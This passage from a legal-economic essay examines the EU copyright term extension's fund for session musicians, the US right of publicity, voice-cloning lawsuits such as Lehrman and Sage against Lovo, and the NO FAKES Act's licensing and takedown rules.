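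The two sides also disagreed about what the public would pay. In the high scenario the music industry gained €843 million, and the academics put the loss to everyone else at just over €1 billion. They counted the industry's whole gain as a cost to others and added 20 percent for people deterred by higher prices. The Commission expected no rise in prices, because download shops charged the same for protected and unprotected tracks. The academics thought it absurd that labels could gain so much at nobody's expense. But in *EU Extends Copyright Protection From 50 To 70 Years* (Standeford, 2011), a spokesman for the labels' international federation said the money would come from companies that reissue unprotected recordings. That is possible, and listeners would then pay no more than before. The main evidence on prices, a comparison of 129 albums in the PricewaterhouseCoopers report, was too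 weak to settle the question because it did not consider which albums faced competing editions.

### British doubts

Cambridge economists wrote their review for the Gowers Review, an inquiry into intellectual property for the British Treasury. They estimated that 45 more years of copyright would add less than 1 percent to the value of a recording's first 50 years, because royalties so far in the future are worth little today, as with a new book. In 2006 Andrew Gowers, a former editor of the Financial Times, opposed any extension for musicians, according to *Copyright changes would only earn fifty cents a year for artists* in Out-Law News.

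The UK government supported a longer term from 2009 anyway. When it put the Directive into British law, it estimated a net cost to business of £0.3 million a year. The RPC (2013), the committee that checks such estimates, accepted the figure but wanted a better explanation of why the government should act. The figure leaves out what listeners pay and does not show how labels and musicians divide the gains. Because the estimated cost was so small, the government took a "relatively light touch approach" to collecting evidence when it later reviewed the law in *Copyright term extension for sound recordings*.

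### What musicians have received

The best figures come from PPL, the British collecting society for performers and record companies, which has run the fund since Britain adopted the Directive. The fund collected £15.5 million in its first ten years (PPL 2024). If all of that came from the required 20 percent of revenue, the labels earned about £77.5 million from these recordings and kept about £62 million before paying royalties to the featured artists.

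In December 2025 the fund paid £2.3 million to more than 20,000 musicians who had played on recordings from 1963 to 1973, according to PPL (2025). That is at most £115 each on average, down from about £153 a year earlier, when the same sum went to some 15,000 people. Individual payments probably vary widely, since a player on a Christmas hit that is popular again every year will earn far more than one on a forgotten single. The fund's payments were less than 1 percent of the £277.7 million that PPL paid out in 2025.

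These payments are small, but they are larger than the academics predicted for most performers and well within the Commission's range once its figures are corrected. The comparison is rough because the forecasts are averages across all performers, while PPL's average covers only those the fund paid. Without the Directive, flat-fee musicians would have had no legal claim to this money. Still, a pension supplement of £115 a year is a weak justification for a law that left most of the revenue with record companies.

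There is much less information about the other EU countries. In *The seven-year itch* (2018), Ramalho and Lopez-Tarruella, who had studied the Directive for the European Parliament, called the gains to performers "modest at best". At that time they knew of only two countries, Spain and the UK, where collecting societies were paying out the fund. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Directive 2011/77/EU* (2025), which was due by November 2016 but appeared in July 2025, described slow but steady growth in the fund in seven countries, including Germany, Spain and Poland. It also described obstacles in some countries. In Slovenia, the collecting society expected the fund to raise too little to justify the cost of running it. In Poland, a state company that no longer exists made the old recordings. The label that now exploits them does not count as their "producer", so it owes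 the fund nothing.

The Commission found that performers had ended contracts under the return clause "only in very few cases". A recording on a streaming service counts as available, so a label can keep its rights by leaving the file online. The clause may have encouraged labels to put old recordings online, which would be good for listeners, but streaming gave them a reason to do that anyway. The Commission also found signs that labels and performers had written the clean slate into their contracts, but it could say little about the sums involved.

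The Commission nevertheless concluded that the Directive had met its objectives and needed no revision. The evidence in its report does not support such confidence. The Commission admitted that it could hardly separate the effect of the longer term from that of streaming, and the performers it surveyed had seen little increase in revenue. Collecting societies and musicians' associations said the fund had made only a limited difference. The report gives no EU-wide total for the fund and no count of returned recordings. The Commission expects payments to grow as more popular music from the 1970s and 1980s passes its fiftieth year, which seems likely, though the number of musicians sharing the money will grow too.

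### What the musician had to do

Musicians have to do the least to benefit from the clean slate, because the label only has to stop making deductions. The clean slate's weakness is that the Directive did not expressly forbid contracts from overriding it. Sweden allows them to, although the Commission found no evidence that any contract had done so.

Musicians have to do almost as little to be paid from the fund. The label owes the money whether or not anyone claims it, and the collecting society collects it. But the society has to know who played on a record 50 years ago, and labels often did not keep track of musicians they had paid only once. The Directive makes labels supply information about the fund only when a performer asks for it, and none of the seven countries that Ramalho and Lopez-Tarruella examined required more. If labels had been obliged to hand over the names and earnings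 automatically, elderly musicians would not have had to ask. A similar duty on whoever now exploits the recording would have closed the gap in Poland.

Performers have to invoke the return clause themselves. Before they can end the contract, they have to know that the right exists, find out whether the label is still offering the recording and, in some countries, get every other performer on it to agree. Governments could also let performers renegotiate old contracts, but only France appears to have introduced this option because of the Directive, and the Commission had no evidence that anyone had used it.

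The Centre for Intellectual Property Policy & Management, the Institute for Information Law and the Max Planck Institute, which criticised the Directive, proposed in *The Proposed Directive for a Copyright Term Extension* (2009) that any extra years should last only for the artist's lifetime, that labels should be unable to acquire them, and that collecting societies should manage them. The Commission had rejected a term based on performers' lives because many people can play on one recording, and tracking the deaths of a whole orchestra would indeed be difficult. That objection does not apply to a fixed extension of 20 years that labels cannot acquire. A label that signed a guitarist in 1965 is very unlikely to have paid for years of protection that Parliament and the Council added in 2011.

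## The right of publicity in American courts

European law preserved some income for session musicians by forbidding them to sign it away. American law on names, faces and voices began with a similar restriction, since nobody could sell the old privacy right, but many states later dropped it.

### A right that nobody could sell

In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of posters without asking her. After a public outcry, the state legislature passed a law in 1903 that required written consent to use a living person's name or picture in advertising or trade. The law applied even to people who, like Roberson, were not famous and had no modelling career.

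Celebrities could use privacy law as well. Rothman found that some of them won large sums, although lawyers later argued that the law was useless to people who had sought publicity. Jack Binns, a ship's telegraph operator, became world famous for calling for help after an accident at sea. When a film company made a drama about the rescue, he was already performing in a show about it at Coney Island, so he is unlikely to have sued mainly because he disliked the attention. He won $12,500 in 1911, worth around $300,000 when Rothman wrote in 2019. A bullfighter won $5,000 in 1936, or about $90,000 in 2019 money, because a newsreel had shown his performance without his consent.

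Baseball players sold permission to put their names on bats and their faces on cards. In 1935 the maker of Louisville Slugger bats sued a rival that was using players' names on its own bats. A federal appeals court held that the players' right in their names could not pass from one buyer to the next. But it upheld the order against the rival where the names suggested that players had endorsed its bats. Players and their licensees could therefore protect a deal without anyone selling the right itself.

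### Chewing gum, film studios and a human cannonball

Lawyers usually date the right of publicity to *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum*, a 1953 federal appeals court decision. Rothman found in the court files that the case was a dispute between two companies that sold gum with baseball cards. No player took part in it, although many lawyers describe the decision as a victory for players. Both companies had bought permission from players, and some players had signed with both. Bowman, which Haelan later took over, said its contracts were exclusive and accused Topps of persuading players to break them.

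Topps's lawyer replied that a player who signed with Bowman had only promised not to sue Bowman, which gave the company nothing to enforce against a rival. Bowman could shut Topps out only if the players had transferred the right itself, as an inventor can transfer a patent, and the lawyer argued that this would make them Bowman's "bond slaves". The trial judge eventually agreed. On appeal, Judge Jerome Frank wrote that even if privacy law could not support an exclusive deal, people also had a separate "right of publicity" in the value of their photographs, which they could assign.

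Frank had no need to create a new right, because New York had already protected the commercial value of people's pictures for decades. A federal court also had no power to invent a right under New York law, and the state's highest court rejected the idea in 1984. The players had little to gain from the new right. They had been able to sell permission to both companies, and a transferable right would have helped the first buyer exclude the second. An exclusive deal can fetch a higher price, but only while companies are competing to sign it.

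The idea survived because it suited other people. Melville Nimmer, later a leading copyright scholar, promoted it in a 1954 article while he was a lawyer for Paramount Pictures. California courts had recently struck down the long contracts that tied actors to one studio. Owning an actor's name, face and voice would give a studio a new way to control the actor, and Nimmer gave the example of a studio stopping an actress from advertising swimsuits. Harold Gordon, a Chicago lawyer who argued in 1960 for a right that heirs could inherit, represented relatives of the gangster Al Capone. They wanted payment for films and television series about him, but privacy claims ended at death. Rothman's account of Nimmer's motives is partly guesswork, and she thinks he also wanted to build an academic reputation. Gordon openly said he wanted to escape the limits of privacy law.

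The right of publicity gained authority in 1977, when the Supreme Court ruled for Hugo Zacchini, a human cannonball whose entire fifteen-second act had been shown on the evening news. By five votes to four, the Court held that the constitutional protection of free speech did not shield the television station. The majority compared Zacchini's right to a patent or a copyright, because the prospect of payment encourages performers to invest in an act. This reasoning suits a human cannonball, whose audience may not pay to see what it has already watched at home. It does not apply to Abigail Roberson, whose claim concerned her face rather than an act she had invested in. Zacchini settled on the second day of his trial for less than he had asked.

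Elvis Presley died a few months after the ruling, and several courts had to decide who, if anyone, now owned the right to his image. If that right was like a copyright, it seemed natural that it should outlive him. California and Tennessee both passed laws in 1984 that made the right last after death. It now lasts for 70 years after death in California and 100 in Indiana, while in Tennessee it can last for as long as somebody keeps using it commercially.

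### What the buyer of a right can do

Rothman imagines that the singer Ariana Grande, a vegan, had permanently signed over her right of publicity to her first manager. The manager could try to stop her from appearing on a billboard for an animal charity. He could also license a computer-generated Grande to advertise lunch meat. Grande could not bring a publicity claim over the fake, because the manager, as owner of the right, would have authorised it. Laws against false endorsement might help her, but that is uncertain when the owner has given permission.

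The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs American college sport, used to make athletes sign a form that it interpreted as permanently transferring the rights in their names and likenesses. Talent shows have taken similar rights from contestants, and pornography producers have routinely taken them from performers. Courts have enforced some narrower deals. In 1968 a judge upheld an assignment of exclusive rights to a baseball player's identity over the player's objections, and in 1993 a New York court let a model's agent authorise uses that the model opposed.

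Legislators who copied copyright's long terms left out the rule that lets authors take back their rights after 35 years. Because people can sell the right of publicity, they can also lose it involuntarily, in a divorce or to their creditors. Only one court has directly considered a request to transfer a debtor's right of publicity to a creditor. The debtor was O. J. Simpson, and in 2006 the judge compared the transfer to involuntary servitude.

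That decision reassures some lawyers, who expect judges to refuse to enforce any contract that takes over someone's whole identity. Rothman thinks it unwise to rely on this, and the leading treatise writer on the subject believes that such a contract would stand unless the person had signed under duress. Rothman concedes that the worst cases have not yet happened in public. But a contract can do harm without reaching a judge. A former talent-show contestant who receives a threatening letter from the producer will probably turn down an advertisement, because finding out whether the contract is valid would cost more than the job pays.

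A transferable right of publicity benefits people whose fame has resale value. They can sell the right for a lump sum, use it to reduce their taxes or leave it to their children. Stars also have lawyers to keep dangerous clauses out of their contracts, while people at the start of their careers have neither the lawyers nor the resale value.

### Who has sued

Stars have used the courts to widen the right as well as to enforce it. After Bette Midler refused to sing in a commercial for Ford, its advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. In 1988 a federal appeals court held that Midler could sue, although the commercial used neither her name nor a recording of her. Four years later the same court let Vanna White, who turned the letters on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*, sue Samsung over an advertisement showing a robot in a wig and gown beside a board like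 the one on the show. In 1997 it let two actors from the comedy *Cheers* sue over robots in airport bars, even though the bars' operator had a licence from Paramount to use the characters.

These decisions let famous people license more uses of their identities, which left everyone else less free to refer to them. A Missouri court upheld the basis for a multimillion-dollar verdict over a comic book that used a hockey player's name. Rothman doubts that such a wide right encourages much useful work. The extra reward tends to go to people who need it least, because the athletes who earn most from endorsements are usually those with the highest salaries.

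The right seems hard to value, even for a star. In a tax dispute over Michael Jackson's estate, estimates for his publicity rights ranged from $2,000 to more than $430 million (Cuntz, Lutes and Sahli, *Elvis' Ghost or Digital Replica*, 2025).

College athletes recovered far more as a group than any of them could have won alone. Cuntz and colleagues cite a settlement that pays them $2.8 billion for the use of their names, images and likenesses. The athletes sued mainly under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree not to compete, because the colleges had jointly limited what players could receive. Many of these athletes already had a right of publicity under state law, but it brought them little while the colleges kept to their agreement. The case supports Doctorow's view that a right is worth little without competing buyers. It is also evidence that such rights have some value,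 because the players had something worth selling once the restrictions began to ease.

Most people have much smaller claims, usually worth less than the cost of suing. Some turn to the free notice system that Congress created for copyright owners to ask websites to remove copies. It was never meant for faces and voices, but people can still try to use it for them. Cuntz and colleagues found that notices mentioning deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) rose by about 16 percent a month between October 2022 and January 2024. At that rate, the number grows almost sixfold in a year.

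### Celebrities who lost the right at death

Cuntz and colleagues, two of them at the World Intellectual Property Organization and one at the U.S. Copyright Office, produced the first statistical study of publicity rights. They used the different dates on which five states introduced publicity rights that last after death: Hawaii in 2009, Alabama and Virginia in 2015, Arkansas in 2016 and New York in 2021. Each law covered only people who died after it took effect, so the right ended at death for a New York singer who died in 2020 but continued for one who died in 2022.

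The main comparison covers 1,099 celebrities from these states who lost the right and 219 who kept it. For each one, the researchers collected yearly figures on Google searches between 2004 and 2023. They could not simply compare searches before and after death, because death itself makes people look up a celebrity. Their model therefore has a separate term for each effect:

outcome = state + year + λ × dead + μ × right lost + other factors.

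The model includes the term λ for everyone who has died, but μ only for those who lost the right. Because the model uses logarithms, the estimate for searches, μ = −0.160, means that losing the right multiplied searches by e^−0.160, or 0.85, a 15 percent reduction compared with keeping it.

Searches for these celebrities still rose after they died. The estimate for λ was 0.249, which implies that searches rose by about 28 percent in the first years after death if the estate kept the right. If it lost the right, they rose by about 9 percent. Losing the right raised copyright registrations by 386 percent and copyright takedown notices by 1,646 percent, but these increases are also relative to estates that kept it.

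| Approximate change after death | Right kept | Right lost |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches | +28% | +9% |
| Copyright registrations | −78% | +6% |
| Copyright takedown notices | −91% | +55% |

These figures follow from the published estimates but are rough, because the model treats years with no activity separately. Estates that kept the right largely stopped enforcing copyright, while those that lost it continued. The average celebrity in the sample accounted for only 0.04 takedown notices a year, or one every 25 years, so a few busy estates could produce a very large percentage. For registrations, the margin of error runs from an increase of about 50 percent to one of about 1,500 percent.

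The direction of the result makes sense, however. Elvis's estate can charge for his image and use the music to advertise it, or do the reverse. An estate with no right in the image will guard the music more closely. The study found a similar shift towards trademarks. Celebrities without publicity rights had an 8.6 percent chance of having registered their name as a trademark, compared with 2.5 percent for those with them. Some of that difference may arise because people who value one kind of right choose to live where they can get it.

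Abolishing publicity rights after death would therefore free less material for the public than one might expect. A fan could sell an Elvis mug but might find it harder to keep an Elvis video online. Estates would gain less than the full value of a new right because they already make up for some of its absence in other ways.

The researchers also compared what advertisers bid to appear beside searches for celebrities' names, using 46,093 names with publicity rights and 100,934 without, from all fifty states. Where there was no right, advertisers paid 13 percent more per click and competed 4 percent more intensely. The average price in the sample was six cents, so the price difference was less than a cent. Prices were available for only twelve months, and the researchers could not follow the same celebrity before and after losing the right, so the results may partly reflect which sorts of celebrity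 live in which states.

Cuntz and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that publicity rights can benefit society. They argue that the right reduces competition to sell things under a celebrity's name, which gives the estate a reason to promote that celebrity, and that the extra searches suggest total business grows. The claim about incentives is more convincing than the claim about growth, because a well-promoted dead singer may attract attention that would otherwise have gone to a living one, which the study does not test. More competition to sell under the name could also give fans more choice. Cuntz and colleagues acknowledge that their result is necessary but not sufficient to show a benefit.

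The data also have weaknesses. The researchers had to match celebrities across databases by name, so they dropped short names and gave more weight to long ones. Estimates of statistical uncertainty are less reliable because all the changes in law come from five states. The study still passed several useful checks. For example, the two groups had followed similar trends before death, and the researchers found no sign that the mix of celebrities in these states had changed ahead of the new laws.

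The study covers only people famous enough to appear in a database built largely from Wikipedia, and it uses searches and bids as substitutes for income. It gives good reason to think that estates gain from publicity rights after death. It cannot show how much they gain, how much of the money goes to relatives rather than companies that have bought the rights, or whether a right of publicity helps living, working actors.

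### Two voice actors against Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are New York actors who record voice-overs. Lovo, a company in Berkeley, California, sold a subscription service that turned text into speech. The facts that follow come from the actors' complaint, and no court has tested them. In *Opinion and Order*, the federal judge, Oetken (2025), had to assume they were true when deciding which claims could go ahead.

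In October 2019 an anonymous customer contacted Sage through Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers, and asked her to read test scripts for radio advertisements. The customer, whom the actors later identified as one of Lovo's founders, said the recordings were for internal use only. Sage received $400. In May 2020 a Lovo employee, also anonymous, hired Lehrman to record material for "research purposes". Lehrman asked for and received a guarantee that the recordings would be used for nothing else, and delivered them for $1,200.

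In July 2023 Lehrman and Sage heard a podcast about the Hollywood strikes whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. The producers had used Lovo, which was selling a clone of Lehrman's voice as "Kyle Snow" and a clone of Sage's as "Sally Coleman". The company had also played one of Sage's recordings beside its imitation to impress investors. When the actors complained, Lovo replied that it had permission, that sales of the two voices were negligible and that it had removed the voices. The actors said the voices were still available and customers might have used Lehrman's in hundreds of thousands of projects. They sued in May 2024, for themselves and for everyone else whose voice Lovo had used without permission.

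Oetken ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss the case in July 2025. The main results were as follows.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The messages on Fiverr could form a binding contract |
| Federal trademark law: false association | Failed | A trademark has to identify where a product comes from |
| Federal trademark law: false advertising | Failed | Customers preferred Lovo because it was cheaper, not because of a false statement covered by the law |
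| Copyright: playing Sage's recording to investors | Survived | Lovo used part of the actual recording |
| Copyright: training the model | Failed, with permission to try again | The complaint never explained what training involves |
| Copyright: speech in the cloned voices | Failed | Copyright in a recording does not forbid imitation |
| New York right over name, picture and voice | Survived | A clone of a voice can count as a use of the voice |
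| New York consumer law | Survived | Lovo promised customers commercial rights that it may not have had |

Copyright gave the actors little help because it protected their recordings but not their voices. The statute expressly allows a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one. Congress wrote that rule with human imitators in mind, but Oetken saw no basis for treating machine imitation differently.

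The New York law that arose from Roberson's case filled the gap. Lovo argued that the law's older sections, which include the word "voice", did not cover digital replicas of living people, because the state had added a section on digital replicas of the dead in 2021. Oetken rejected this argument. New York's courts had already held that a computer-made image could count as a person's portrait, so legislators did not need to repeat the point. Using a made-up name did not help Lovo either, since people could still recognise the voice.

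Lovo also argued that the actors had sued too late. New York requires such claims to be filed within a year of first publication, and Lovo had begun using the voices well before May 2023. A claim over a photograph in an old advertisement would probably have expired. But Lovo's software kept producing new speech in the actors' voices, and Oetken thought it plausible that this restarted the one-year period. If other judges agree, people who discover a clone years after its creation will find it easier to sue.

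The contracts matter as much as the statute. Under Fiverr's standard terms, the buyer normally gets the copyright in whatever the freelancer delivers. Voice-overs are an exception, and a customer has to pay extra to use them in commercials. Lovo admitted that it had not paid extra. Lehrman and Sage had also asked, in writing, what the recordings were for. An actor who had not asked, on a website without that exception, might have had a much weaker case. The New York right also protected both of them, because living people there cannot transfer it and a company needs written consent for each person whose identity it uses.

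The actors filed a more detailed complaint three weeks after the ruling, and Lovo again asked Oetken to dismiss the claim about training. The company filed for liquidation on 27 May 2026, according to Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026), and the hearing on its request never took place. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the debtor, and Oetken suspended the case in an order reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026). By then the deadline for gathering evidence had been extended twice, to 5 May 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's coverage of the case.

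Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities can hardly include a realistic sum for the lawsuit. If the other debts were paid first, about $227,000 would remain. Lovo had advertised that it built its software from thousands of voices. If only 1,000 of the speakers had valid claims, each would get about $227, before bankruptcy costs and their own legal fees.

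The simple condition for a worthwhile lawsuit leaves this problem out, because it assumes that a losing defendant can pay. A more realistic version is

chance of winning × (damages or the defendant's available assets, whichever is smaller) > cost of suing.

A stronger right increases the chance of winning and perhaps the damages, but plaintiffs still can't collect from a company that has no money. This matters particularly for voice cloning, because a small firm can build a clone from a short recording and sell it worldwide. Lehrman and Sage gained a ruling that other actors can now cite, but two years after they sued, they had established only that their case could continue.

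### Defendants who can pay

Other plaintiffs have sued richer defendants. David Greene, a former host on the American public radio network NPR, is suing Google over a voice in NotebookLM, a research tool that can turn documents into a podcast-style conversation. In October 2026 a California judge refused to dismiss the claims at the outset, as Coats reported in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (2026). Google can afford to pay damages, but it can also afford to defend the case for years.

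Book narrators and other voice professionals have sued Google and Meta for allegedly using their voices to develop AI, and by August 2026 both companies were seeking dismissal, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Ordinary users may have a stake in related cases. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) describes claims that nine technology companies collected users' recordings without consent and trained models on them. The right of publicity is harder to apply to training on many voices than to selling a clone of one, because listeners may not recognise anyone in the result.

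Musicians are testing whether the right of publicity covers software that imitates an artist on request. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that Isbell, a Grammy-winning songwriter, and several others filed a proposed class action against Suno, a company whose software generates songs. They say users can type an artist's name and get music that evokes that artist. Suno answers that the user writes the prompt, that its software replaces artists' names with descriptions of a genre, and that nobody owns a style.

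On 24 November 2026 the plaintiffs added sixteen more acts, including The Chicks and the estates of two artists, according to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026). The next day the judge denied Suno's request to dismiss the earlier complaint because the new one had replaced it, without ruling on the merits. The new complaint also covers a Suno model that the company describes as trained only on licensed music. A licence from a record label may settle the copyright in the recordings, but the musicians argue that Suno still needs their permission to trade on their names and voices. If they win, performers will have their own rights to sell to AI companies, unless they have already signed them over to the label.

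Courts outside America face the same problem. Kenjiro Tsuda, a well-known Japanese voice actor, asked the Tokyo District Court to make TikTok's operator remove more than 180 videos that used a clone of his voice. In September 2026 the court accepted, for the first time in Japan, that the right of publicity can protect a voice. But Tsuda received no money, and he lost the case because the videos and the account behind them were already gone.

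## Bills giving everyone a right over their voice and face: NO FAKES and Denmark

The performers in these lawsuits had to rely on laws that predate voice cloning. Two bills would give everyone, famous or not, rights specifically over digital replicas of themselves. The American NO FAKES Act would create a new property right. Denmark's bill would amend the country's copyright law, mainly so that people can have fakes of themselves removed from the internet.

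The sponsors of NO FAKES present it as protection for both celebrities and children. In *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, Senator Chris Coons said that neither Tom Hanks nor "an 8th grader in Wilmington" should have to worry about someone stealing their voice or likeness. Both would hold the same right, but Hanks could license his likeness for a great deal of money, while the eighth grader would mostly want a website to take down a video.

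### What people could sign away

The version of the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved would give each person the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or appearance (U.S. Senate, 2026). Nobody could assign this right while alive, and creditors could not take it in bankruptcy. That would rule out the worst contract Rothman imagined, in which a singer permanently signs her identity over to her first manager.

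People could still license the right, even exclusively. An adult's licence would last no more than ten years, and the adult would have to sign it personally. It would also have to include "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses". A licence for someone under 18 would last no more than five years, would end when they turned 18 and would need a court's approval.

A ten-year licence can cover most of a performer's career. NO FAKES counts anyone who has acquired the right to authorise replicas as a "right holder", so a singer who gave her label an exclusive licence for musical replicas could not make her own without its permission. The bill does not stop the label from asking for another ten years when the first licence ends. It also sets no minimum price and does not require the label to pass on a share of the revenue, so a newcomer might license her replica rights for nothing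 to get a contract.

The EFF and its allies worried about ordinary users who click through a platform's terms. American law generally accepts electronic signatures, so a platform could try to collect licences with a tick box. The main obstacle is that a licence must describe the uses it allows. A clause allowing "any use in our services" ought to fail, but one allowing "videos of you recommending products to your friends" might pass, even though few users would read it.

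Rothman objects more fundamentally that nobody should control another person's likeness, and that a licence can authorise deception. Suppose an actor licenses her replica for skincare advertisements, and the company makes it praise a cream she has never tried. She has agreed to that kind of use, and the bill doesn't require the company to tell viewers that the replica is artificial. Laws against false advertising might still apply. Supporters can reply that a ban on licensing would take income from actors who want to license their replicas. Requiring the actor to approve each finished replica would meet part of Rothman's objection and still allow licensing, but viewers could still mistake the replica for the real actor.

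### Seventy years after death

After death the right passes to heirs, who may sell it outright. It lasts for ten years, and the owner can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death. Each renewal requires a filing with the Copyright Office and a sworn statement of authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness in the previous two years.

This requirement resembles the European rule that record labels must use old recordings or lose their rights to them, and it has the same weakness. The committee added a clause that counts a film or recording as use if it is commercially available. A dead singer's heirs could therefore renew the right for as long as a streaming service offered the songs.

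Suppose a singer's replica earns $1,000 a year, and the singer expects to live another 40 years. At 7 percent interest, the 70 years of income after death are worth about $950 to the singer today, and about $14,160 to the heirs when the singer dies. Roughly half of the heirs' amount comes from the first ten years, so the renewal rule matters. The exact maximum hardly matters, because 50 years of income, the length of protection in the Danish plan, would still be worth about $13,800 to the heirs.

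NO FAKES would also cover people who are dead. The committee added a 90-day window in which the heirs of someone who died at least ten years ago could register, provided they had kept up authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness. Elvis Presley died in 1977, so whoever now owns the rights to his image could hold a federal right until 2047. This would be a pure windfall, like Disney's in 1998. Families may have good reasons other than money to stop a fake of a dead parent, but a right to have the fake removed would be enough, and that right would not need to be saleable.

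### Who would have to pay

The bill covers only highly realistic replicas that are readily identifiable as a particular person. Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, describes it as covering people who produce or distribute replicas, but the committee's text imposes liability only for making them available to the public, so someone who makes a fake and keeps it private would not be liable.

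The NO FAKES bill excludes news and sports reports, documentaries and biographical works, and genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. It also excludes "fleeting or negligible" uses. A documentary loses its exclusion if viewers would wrongly think the person took part, and none of the exclusions applies to sexually explicit fakes.

Under NO FAKES, companies that make AI tools would be liable only if a tool is mainly for copying specifically identified people without permission, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. The maker of a general video generator would normally not be liable. That helps explain why OpenAI and IBM can support the bill, because the legal risk would fall mostly on users, platforms that ignore complaints and specialist cloning services.

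| Who shared the fake | Minimum award |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that tried in good faith to follow the removal rules | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work |

A winning plaintiff can instead claim actual losses plus the defendant's profits if that total is higher. Unlike copyright's statutory damages, the fixed sums do not depend on registration. A losing defendant must also pay the plaintiff's legal fees, but a winning defendant recovers fees only if the plaintiff sued in bad faith. A record label with an exclusive contract could sue over a fake of its artist, and the bill doesn't require the label to share the award with the artist.

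The bill would override state law on digital replicas in expressive works such as films and songs, except for laws that existed on 2 January 2025 and laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. The New York law that Lehrman and Sage used against Lovo would therefore remain available. The exceptions also leave a gap in the bill's ban on assignment, because a company could still permanently buy a performer's right of publicity in states that allow its sale. The company would need a federal licence to make replicas of the performer, but it could probably use the state right to stop the performer from licensing replicas to anyone else.

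### A pupil who wants a video removed

If a classmate makes a realistic video of a 15-year-old girl confessing to a theft and posts it on a large video site, the girl or a parent can send the site a signed notice that identifies her and the video. They must also state that they believe in good faith that the video is an unauthorised replica and that no exclusion applies. Sending the notice is free and doesn't require a lawyer.

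The site must remove the video as soon as is "technologically and practically feasible", but the bill sets no fixed number of hours. The site must also remove later uploads that match the video's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular file. The site chooses the fingerprinting method, so a cropped copy might go undetected and require another notice. The bill applies only to fakes available to the public, so it would probably not cover a video that pupils share in a private group chat.

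If the classmate posted the video anonymously, the girl's family could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the site to identify the account's owner, and then sue. If the lawsuit cost $50,000, the same invented figure as in the teacher's example, and a losing defendant paid the fees, suing would be worthwhile only at the following chances of winning.

| Defendant | Damages | Chance of winning needed |
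|---|---|---|
| Classmate | $5,000 | More than 91% |
| Site that tried to follow the rules | $25,000 | More than 67% |
| Site that ignored them | $750,000 | More than 6% |

The table assumes that the defendant can pay. If the classmate's family had only $20,000, even a certain victory would leave the girl's family $30,000 out of pocket. The threat of $750,000 is useful mainly for giving sites a strong reason to act on notices, which saves most victims from having to sue. So the girl would gain a good deal from the bill's removal procedure and very little from its property right.

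### A parody maker who wants a video back

Suppose an amateur satirist posts a video in which a senator's cloned voice sings about the senator's donors. The senator sends a notice, and the site removes the video. The bill excludes parody, but the site has to act before any court has considered whether the exclusion applies. Removing the video costs the site almost nothing, whereas if the site leaves it up and a court later rules that it isn't parody, the site owes at least $25,000. The bill gives some relief to sites that reasonably believed a video was not a digital replica, but none to those that reasonably believed it was parody.

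The maker may send a counter-notice, which requires:

- a handwritten signature, witnessed in person by a notary;
- a statement under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, with a short explanation;
- a name, address, telephone number and email address;
- consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court.

The senator's own notice must also give contact details, but any signature is enough, without a notary. The penalty of perjury applies only to people who sign on someone else's behalf. The Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, a briefing from the adult entertainment industry's trade association, points out that copyright law accepts an electronic signature on a counter-notice.

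Even after receiving a valid counter-notice, the site may choose whether to restore the video. If it does, it must wait at least 14 days, by which time a topical joke may have lost its audience. It must also pass a copy of the counter-notice to the senator, who can then sue. For the maker, sending one is worthwhile only if

chance of restoration × value of the video > cost of the form + chance of a lawsuit × cost of defending it.

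Suppose the video would earn $500, the site is certain to restore it, and the notary and paperwork cost $50. If a defence would cost $50,000, a 1 percent chance of a lawsuit is enough to make the counter-notice lose money on average. The maker would pay for the defence even after winning, unless the senator had sued in bad faith. A maker who lost would pay $5,000 in damages and both sides' legal fees, for a total of $105,000. The maker would owe another $25,000 if the court found a knowing misrepresentation in the counter-notice, which under the bill includes failing to consider the issues in good faith.

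The same penalty applies to false removal notices, but it offers little to someone with a small loss. The award is $25,000 or the actual damages plus legal fees, whichever is greater. If the maker can recover those fees, which the wording leaves unclear, the award would be $50,500 against a cost of $50,000, so the maker would need a 99 percent chance of winning to break even.

This supports the prediction in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* (Mullin, 2026), an EFF article, that the bill will make lawful speech easier to suppress. The notary requirement is useful because someone who anonymously torments a classmate is unlikely to visit a notary. But it also deters honest satirists, and the people they mock are often those who can most easily afford to sue. Nobody yet knows how often this would happen.

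### What changed in the Senate

The NO FAKES Act began as a discussion draft in 2023 and was introduced as a bill in 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* by the law firm Manatt. The latest version, introduced on 20 May 2026, added the counter-notice and the exclusions for libraries and archives. Representative Salazar's office presented the counter-notice as a better protection for free speech. The new version also widened the legal protection for platforms, as Robertson reported in *US deepfake legislation would expand safe harbor, takedown system* (2026). The EFF still signed a letter asking the Judiciary Committee not to advance the bill as it stood.

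The committee approved an amended text by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June. The main changes affected the following points.

| Subject | Text of May 2026 | Committee's text |
|---|---|---|
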